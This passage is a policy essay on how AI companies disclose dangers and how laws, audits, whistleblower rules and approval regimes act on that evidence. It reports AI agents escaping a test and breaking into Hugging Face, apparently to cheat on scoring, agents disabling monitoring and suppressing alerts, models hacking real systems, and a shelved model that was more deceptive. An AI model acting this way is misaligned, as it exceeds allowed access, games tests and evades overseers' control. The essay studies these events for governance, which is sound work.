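An employee could tell the authorities about the March test the morning after it. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a danger, or to silence them by contract. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with authority to deal with the problem, and in Illinois also to the emergency management agency. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

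Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports, give monthly updates to the person who reported the problem and inform the company's officers and directors at least quarterly. In California, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The safety staff who ran the March test would have this protection, but an engineer who read about the test on a company message board probably would not. In Illinois, that engineer could rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which protects any employee who in good faith tells a public body about a substantial and specific danger. Kwon and Casper observe that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. New York's general labour law partly fills the gap by protecting employees who report such dangers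 to a supervisor or public body. In the EU, the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

These protections are most useful when a company is hiding something, because an insider may be the only person who can reveal it. But they provide early evidence less dependably than a regular report does. The tester would have to decide whether the result showed a specific and substantial danger or only a fault in the monitoring software. She would also risk her career, because other AI companies might not want to hire her even if she won compensation in a lawsuit. The California and Illinois AI laws protect reports to officials and managers, not to newspapers. California's attorney general must report on these disclosures every year from January 2027, but only in anonymised and combined form.

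### Audits

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports any material failures to comply and assesses the company's internal controls.

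If a similar test took place in March 2028, the auditor could find the result in the company's files and compare it with the summary the company had sent to the state. A company that expects this has a good reason to write an honest summary. But the audit might come months later, and the law sets no deadline for finishing it. The public will see only a redacted copy of the report, and the state agency and attorney general will receive the same copy.

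The Illinois audit checks whether a company has followed the law and its own risk framework, not whether its models are safe. A company with a vague framework could pass easily. The European Code also requires independent evaluators to test the models themselves, with some exceptions, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company had run its monitoring test, an evaluator might find a way around the monitoring that the company had missed. But the Code requires a full assessment mainly before release, so a model could be used internally for months before an outside evaluator examined it.

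Developers choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes one year's auditor's report can hire another auditor the next, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. The state could remove much of that incentive by assigning the auditors itself and billing the developers.

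## What developers' disclosures have revealed and what followed

In the second half of 2026, people outside the leading AI companies learned about several dangers that someone inside them had already noticed. Most of the evidence came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Disclosure laws were in force in California and the European Union by then, but most of the evidence became public in other ways, including a victim's blog post, newspaper reports and a filing for a sale of shares.

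### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

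Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. The next day they connected the agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement the following day, 21 July.

Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May a team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which the responding staff traced to an earlier run of the same test. OpenAI says in its technical report that they did not think it necessary to stop the run.

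OpenAI says the leaders responsible for security did not know about the message board or understand its importance when they dealt with a related incident on 5 July. The information asymmetry therefore began inside the company. If OpenAI had been required to report what it knew, the people writing the report might have left out the message board in good faith. OpenAI could also have known more, because it did not run its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

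California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because the agents had not killed or injured anyone and the law excludes some behaviour that occurs during safety tests. That exclusion may not apply, since it covers tests designed to bring out deception and OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Officials could not have raised this question without first hearing about the break-in.

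OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR brought in a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Three researchers spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The company excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems, and its own investigation and planned repairs. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why its staff missed the signs in May.

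OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report mentions. METR took no payment, apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to models for its experiments. It admits that in some decisions about the text, it took into account that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

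A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

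State governments began to act within weeks. On 4 August state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve its records, and on 24 August Alabama announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI admitted its involvement.

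The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also says that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

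These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the suit seemed to single it out for something every major AI lab had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Incidents in Anthropic's tests

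Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported a separate incident.

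Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's disclosure may have led Anthropic to review its own tests, or Anthropic may already have been preparing to publish. Knowing when Anthropic's staff discovered each incident would show which is true, but those dates are unknown.

KQED pointed out in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed such failures, and that the others' silence did not mean they had none. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had too (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). One company's disclosure can therefore make it easier to ask its rivals whether they have had similar failures, though reporters might have asked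 anyway once they knew about the Hugging Face incident.

### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

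This was fairly easy to correct because the model had no outside customers yet. But the company made the decision alone, and the public heard about it afterwards. The three state laws require a public report only when a developer releases a model, so voters might never have heard about this one without the press.

The news reports did not include the tests' dates or results. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Someone who had read only the September reports could not have judged whether OpenAI had eliminated the deception or only reduced it enough to meet its own standard.

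### Resignations and staff warnings

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

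Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

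These warnings deserve some weight because they go against the interests of the employees who give them, who often own shares in their company and can lose more than a career by resigning. But the warnings are mostly judgments, which outsiders can't check without the test results behind them. "Many employees" could mean fifty or a thousand. People who see much the same evidence can also sound alarming or reassuring depending on the question. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models low-risk.

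On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. Their departure could pressure the companies, but it would also remove some of the people most likely to notice and report a danger.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and has let METR compare them with private evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-assisted research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

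In its August report, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. On 20 October METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do so much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

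METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This limits what candor can achieve. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that the risk from a model is high. The developer's method reports a low risk 95% of the time when the risk really is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. If the developer publishes a report of low risk, the chance that the risk is high falls only to about 14%:

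0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

If the method missed only 10% of high risks, the same report would reduce the chance to less than 3%. Publishing the weaker method's results in full would not make it any better at finding danger.

METR next investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

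The public can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other developers speed up, much as Ding's model of safety warnings would predict. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out.

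The investigation also revealed a difference between two versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. One indicator in the private version implied 1.97. The public statement could therefore have been correct while leaving readers too confident that the figure was well below two.

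The figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

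Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. In early November, it said in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before such a sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Investors could read the amended S-1 before the shares went on sale on 19 November, but they had no more access to the redacted evidence than anyone else.

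### How long outsiders waited

| Evidence | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Interval | Route | What the public still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signs of OpenAI's agents evading controls | Late May | 5 to 26 August | 10 to 13 weeks | Voluntary reports | An outside account of why staff missed the signs |
| Alarm during an earlier run of OpenAI's test | 27 June | By 26 August | Up to 60 days | Voluntary report | The same |
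| OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day | Voluntary report | Full records of the test |
| More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI | Unknown | 16 November | Unknown | Subpoena and lawsuit | Details of most incidents |
| Four incidents in Anthropic's tests | Unknown | 30 July to 9 September | Unknown | Voluntary reports | Dates of discovery |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's poor test results | Unknown | 28 September | Unknown | Press report | The results themselves |
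| Weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring | Unknown | 20 October | Unknown | Outside evaluator | The withheld examples |
| Anthropic's research might be going more than twice as fast | August or earlier | 5 November | At least 66 days | Outside evaluator | Most of the best evidence |
| Anthropic had met its acceleration threshold | Unknown | 10 November | Unknown | Securities filing | The evidence for its forecast |
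| Coxon's and Robinson's concerns | Unknown | September and early October | Unknown | Resignation | Test results behind the concerns |
| Staff fears about the strongest models | Unknown | 24 November | Unknown | Press report | How many staff, and which tests |

The interval is unknown in seven of the eleven rows, so nobody outside the companies can say whether those disclosures were early. The one-day interval for the break-in somewhat understates the delay, because it starts when OpenAI understood its role and not when its staff first saw a problem. Regulators could make the intervals comparable by requiring developers to state when an employee first noticed the danger, when managers heard about it and when the company confirmed it.

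A date of discovery is harder to give for an opinion than for an incident. An employee may worry for months before deciding that a model is unsafe, and the company may disagree in good faith. But a failed test has a date, and publishing that date would seldom help a competitor or a criminal.

### What each route revealed

OpenAI's voluntary reports were the quickest and by far the most detailed. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages the same day. But OpenAI chose what to include. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the agents had departed from them.

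California obtained the count of more than 80 incidents through legal compulsion, in an investigation under ordinary consumer-protection law. It probably would not have started that investigation without the publicity about Hugging Face. The new AI laws played no visible part. State officials may have learned something from the confidential summaries of internal use that California requires, but the public has no way to find out whether they did.

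METR's reviews were the best check on what Anthropic had said about itself. They showed that the private evidence on monitoring was more worrying than the public evidence, a finding Anthropic had little reason to announce. However, METR conducted its reviews by invitation, and both companies could redact its work. This gives a company a good deal of control over the outsiders best placed to criticise it.

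Companies have more reason to be careful in a securities filing, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. This may be why Anthropic told prospective shareholders plainly that it had met its threshold. The threat of lawsuits could also lead a company to disclose a risk too broadly, since a cautious warning protects it if something goes wrong. This kind of disclosure happens only when a company sells securities to the public, so a privately owned developer could reach the same threshold without telling anyone.

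Press reports and resignations reached voters without the company's approval and revealed disagreements that official reports tend to play down. They are poor sources of technical detail, because a journalist can discover that a model failed its tests but will rarely obtain enough data for an outside scientist to repeat the tests.

### What the disclosures changed

The clearest effect was on investigations. The state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August that they were relying on facts "already in the public record", and California's complaint is mainly about the break-in. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both kept quiet, the states would probably not have known what to investigate. Officials could also begin at once because they already had the power to investigate misleading business practices.

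The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has used similar powers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, as part of an inquiry that had begun that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October. The agency's questions suggest that the incidents were part of the reason for the inquiry, but it has not published enough to show which disclosure, if any, prompted it. The inquiry began before METR's autumn reviews and probably before Coxon resigned, so the reviews did not prompt it and the resignation probably did not either.

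California's suit also shows why a company might regret being candid. Boone reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's statement in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The attorney general also cited a later OpenAI study, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's lawyers may now advise it to publish less. But the state accuses the company of a lack of transparency, so publishing less would also be legally risky. A court could reduce the temptation to hide evidence by penalising the unsafe testing and misleading statements while treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

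The fines may be small. California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000. A court may count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost the company far more.

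OpenAI had already changed some of those practices. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the internal model that led the attack. It then paused one kind of training on the models it intended to release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models during tests and training that involve software tools. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert.

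The break-in is enough to explain most of these changes, and OpenAI would have had reason to make many of them in secret. It says it was also preparing for its next model's abilities. Publicity may still have affected how far it went. Three days after OpenAI's admission, executives elsewhere in the industry were pressing it for details (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). By the time Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the development of its models, several states had demanded that it preserve evidence.

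The same caution applies to events that happened close together. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that, on the day the state sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during tests before release. OpenAI could hardly have arranged this in a day, but it had known about the state's investigation since September. Anthropic amended its S-1 five days after METR's report on acceleration. METR may have influenced the amendment, since its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, but Anthropic had already written that it might soon meet the threshold. Each company may have acted for several reasons.

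In other cases the developer acted before the public knew, so disclosure clearly did not cause the action. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the press reported it. In July it had also paused a different model after the model escaped from a test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. It told the public only after the pause (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Eight states sued OpenAI in October, after the Hugging Face break-in, but over other matters, mainly ChatGPT's effects on children and its dangerous advice to adults.

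Staff warnings have had less direct influence. In its complaint, California quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quotation supports the state's argument that the danger was urgent, but the case rests mainly on the break-in and OpenAI's statements about safety. Without an incident to investigate, the same warning might have led to little more than newspaper articles.

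Legislation is even harder to trace to these disclosures. The governor of Illinois signed the state's audit law in July, the month the Hugging Face break-in became public, so legislators had almost certainly written the law before they heard about the break-in. Members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligent AI in September, but it has not become law.

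## Who can act on the evidence, and when to act without it

In the invented timing example, an agency that already had the necessary powers could act on early evidence, but a legislature could not. Real institutions also differ in speed, and most control only part of the technology.

### Legislatures, agencies and courts

A legislature can do the most, because it can ban a technology, create an agency to supervise it or change who pays for its harm. It is also usually the slowest to act. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 of the bills that the US Congress passed in 2023 became law.

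Updating a law can take as long as passing one. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run cost less than $6 million. If the governor had signed SB 1047, legislators would have needed another bill to change the $100 million threshold.

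An agency can change a figure like that more quickly if the legislature has given it the power, but agencies can be slow too. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

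Courts can act fairly quickly once someone sues, and a judge can order a company to stop while the case continues. But the plaintiff has to show that the company is probably breaking a law. California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in because the state already had consumer-protection laws. It might have had no case if Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview to everyone without warning in April 2026. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in other companies' software, but Winter and Bullock think such a release would probably have been legal.

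### The data-center votes of November 2026

Voters can sometimes act directly. On 3 November 2026, people in ten US states voted on 41 local measures about data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal to review certain developments more closely. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that less precisely describes all 41 as restrictions on construction.

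These votes gave the public direct control over part of the AI industry, and in many places voters used it before construction began, when changing course was still easy. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports concern about electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger over utility costs and pollution. The knowledge problem hardly arose, because people can learn about these harms from their bills and from towns that already have data centers, without seeing a developer's internal evidence. Voters also already had authority over local land.

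But the votes could not regulate the models themselves. A ban on data centers applies whether a model is safe or dangerous, and it doesn't set rules for what developers test, disclose or withhold. It also applies only within the town. The United States has more than 38,000 counties, cities and townships, so a company that loses a vote in one can look for land in another. Meanwhile, it can train a model in the data centers it already has and offer that model to the people who voted against the new data center.

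The votes therefore show that the public will act on AI when it can see the harm and has the power to prevent it. They are weak evidence that voters would respond the same way to a report that an unreleased model had deceived its testers, and no town could have stopped that model.

### How much evidence regulation needs

A government that wants to act early has to decide how much evidence is enough. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They asked for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that already posed by existing tools. For example, a model that repeats a recipe anyone can find with a search engine adds very little risk.

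Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a high standard of evidence will lead governments to neglect some dangers. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile remarks about a group, but subtle prejudice in its choice of words is harder to detect. Experience is also a poor guide to unprecedented disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. But even a shuttle with a one-in-four chance of failing on each flight would have had about an 8% chance of nine successes in a row (0.75⁹ ≈ 0.08).

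Companies that regulation would affect also pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen researchers who wrote the article had industry ties that it did not disclose. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't make its argument wrong.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. By 2025 the same seventeen researchers, with three others, were urging governments to require more public disclosure from large AI companies, encourage testing before release and protect independent researchers. This time they listed their company ties. They also warned that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to hold back regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that a ban may have to wait for evidence, and both groups want governments to start collecting it now.

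How much evidence a government needs depends on what it proposes to do, so it makes little sense to demand the same proof for a reporting rule as for a ban. Suppose a danger, if real, would cause $100 billion of damage. A ban that cost $20 billion and was certain to prevent the damage would be worthwhile only if the danger had more than a 20% chance of being real. A reporting rule that cost $10 million and raised the chance of preventing the damage by ten percentage points would be worthwhile if the danger had more than a 0.1% chance of being real.

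This supports Casper and colleagues on reporting rules, but it doesn't settle the harder question of when to impose restrictions. A government could collect evidence for years and never feel sure enough to restrict anything. In February 2025, some places were still far from even collecting evidence. Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of their fifteen goals, and the United States only one.

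### Parson's case for acting on weak evidence

Parson's proposals in *Social Control of Technological Risks* are for cases where the evidence is weak but waiting for more could allow serious harm. He wants official assessments to consider dangers that have not yet been scientifically established. Assessors would ask how people might want to use a new capability and state their uncertainty, in numbers if possible. Before an AI model is released, for example, they might ask how a fraudster would use it.

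He also wants governments to be more willing to impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need, possibly including limits on research itself. His example is the gene-editing kit, which hobbyists could buy for about $200 when he wrote. Once thousands of people have such a capability, a government can do little except hope they use it well, so it has to intervene earlier. Published AI weights present much the same problem.

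Controls based on so little knowledge will often be wrong. Parson therefore wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect the controls as they learn more. He also wants legislatures to delegate more authority to expert bodies, including some power to decide which technologies and uses the rules cover.

Parson admits that this would move authority from democratic processes towards technocratic ones, which he calls a "real, albeit incremental, shift". It would also raise questions about how companies could appeal and who would hold the regulators to account. The shift is a considerable drawback if the aim is democratic control, because voters who had no say when a company decided which models were too dangerous may have little more say when a committee of experts decides.

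Legislators could keep some control by making an agency's emergency orders expire unless the legislature votes to renew them, but the orders would have to last long enough for it to vote. In the earlier timing example, an order the agency issued at month 6 would have to last 15 months, because the legislature could not decide until month 21. If the order lasted only six months, the developer could resume signing up customers at month 12, and the technology might be entrenched before legislators voted.

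### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock would avoid most of the early restrictions that Parson is willing to accept. They call their strategy "radical optionality". The government regulates lightly for now but spends heavily on its ability to regulate later. They base it on four assumptions:

- Within ten years, AI could bring about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
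- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, how dangerous it will be or how best to govern it.
- Governments will have to oversee it to some degree because it will matter to national security.
- Governments need years to prepare for this.

Besides reporting rules and expert hiring, Winter and Bullock want audits, wider protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models and better security against the theft of their weights. They would let an agency update the legal definition of a frontier model, which would avoid the difficulty with SB 1047. They also oppose cancelling state AI laws before Congress has a replacement.

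The strategy is radical mainly in its spending. Winter and Bullock would pay for a measure even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. By that reasoning, a $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of success is worthwhile if success would be worth more than $20 billion. Success could plausibly be worth that much if the technology is as important as they expect, but the same calculation would justify almost any programme, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. More funding also wouldn't quickly produce people who know how to test frontier models.

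Winter and Bullock acknowledge that agencies with new powers may look for reasons to use them, so they want elected officials to supervise those agencies closely. They also accept that giving agencies more flexibility can weaken democratic control, but argue that an unprepared government might do more harm by taking over AI development in a rush. They think private bodies could do much of the regulating but could not compel a company that refused to cooperate.

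Winter and Bullock take most seriously the objection that a government might use its new powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents, so they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. This precaution is reasonable, but it weakens their answer to the control problem, because an agency could have good information and excellent staff but no authority to stop a dangerous release.

Winter and Bullock also don't say exactly when a government should start to regulate more strictly. A reader commenting on Bullock (2026), a shorter account of the strategy, called this the harder problem. Winter and Bullock say that strong regulation could become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and grave risks are appearing. People would disagree about whether this had happened by November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Without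 a test for these conditions, a government trying to keep its options open could wait until it was too late to regulate strictly.

Winter and Bullock's case is partly political. In April 2026 they wrote that sweeping measures, such as a moratorium on building data centers, had no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future. Seven months later, voters in Maine approved three local moratoriums that lasted only six months. Winter and Bullock probably had national laws in mind, but the votes suggest that forecasts of what is politically possible can also go out of date quickly.

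### Thresholds agreed in advance

A legislature can settle when to act by passing a conditional rule before the evidence arrives. For example, a law might require that if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer must keep it off the market until outside testers have approved its safeguards. People who disagree about whether a model will ever be able to do this can still agree on what to do if one can. The slow political argument takes place beforehand, so an agency can respond as soon as a test shows the danger.

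Grove City, Ohio, adopted a similar rule for buildings in November. As Bonatesta explains, voters there must now approve any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. If each AI chip and its cooling needed a kilowatt, a data center with 100,000 chips would draw at least 100 megawatts, so the rule would clearly apply.

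Dangerous AI capabilities are much harder to measure. METR's best estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's research was close to the company's threshold of 2, but the real speed-up could have been well below or above it. Suppose the true figure is 2.2 and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. A trigger set at 2 would fail to go off about 25% of the time. Lowering it to 1.7 would cut the failures to about 5%. But if the true figure were 1.8, which the policy treats as acceptable, the lower trigger would go off 63% of the time and the higher one 25%.

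Thresholds also cover only the dangers that legislators have thought of, so they help more with the control problem than with the knowledge problem. They depend heavily on disclosure too, because if only the developer sees the test results, nobody else can tell that it has crossed the threshold.

### Approval before release

When a government needs evidence to stop a model's release, a lack of evidence favours release. A law that requires approval reverses this, because the developer must produce evidence before it can release the model. This gives developers a reason to look for dangers and report what they find, which a duty to disclose alone may not do. They would still have a reason to choose easy tests, so the regulator would need to set some of the tests itself.

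In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and keep disclosing the results. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants AI models to undergo something like the inspections that aircraft must pass. Qualified outsiders would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

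OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days earlier, offers a weaker version. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not stop the release. After deciding what to do, the developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks.

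Khan argues that "mandatory" evaluation here is close to advisory, and that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. If five developers each released four major models a year and CAISI had enough staff to evaluate only twelve of them, the other eight would be released without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests giving CAISI enough money to keep up or extending the deadline for a limited time. Extra time would help with an occasional rush, but if the staff shortage were permanent, the backlog would grow by eight models a year.

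Khan also worries that Congress could cancel the state laws at once, while CAISI would need years to develop its tests and build up a supply of qualified assessors. In the meantime there might be no working rules. OpenAI's proposal never defines "severe risk", and nobody has agreed on how to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. CAISI would work out such measures with the companies it was measuring, which would give them some influence over what counted as dangerous. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks government testers might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

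These criticisms are mostly persuasive, but OpenAI's plan would still give voters an independent finding about each evaluated model, together with the developer's reply, which the state laws do not. Outside assessors would also examine internal models periodically. But the plan's duty to report incidents covers only "deployed models". Less than six weeks after OpenAI published the plan, agents running on an internal model broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the duty would probably not have covered that incident.

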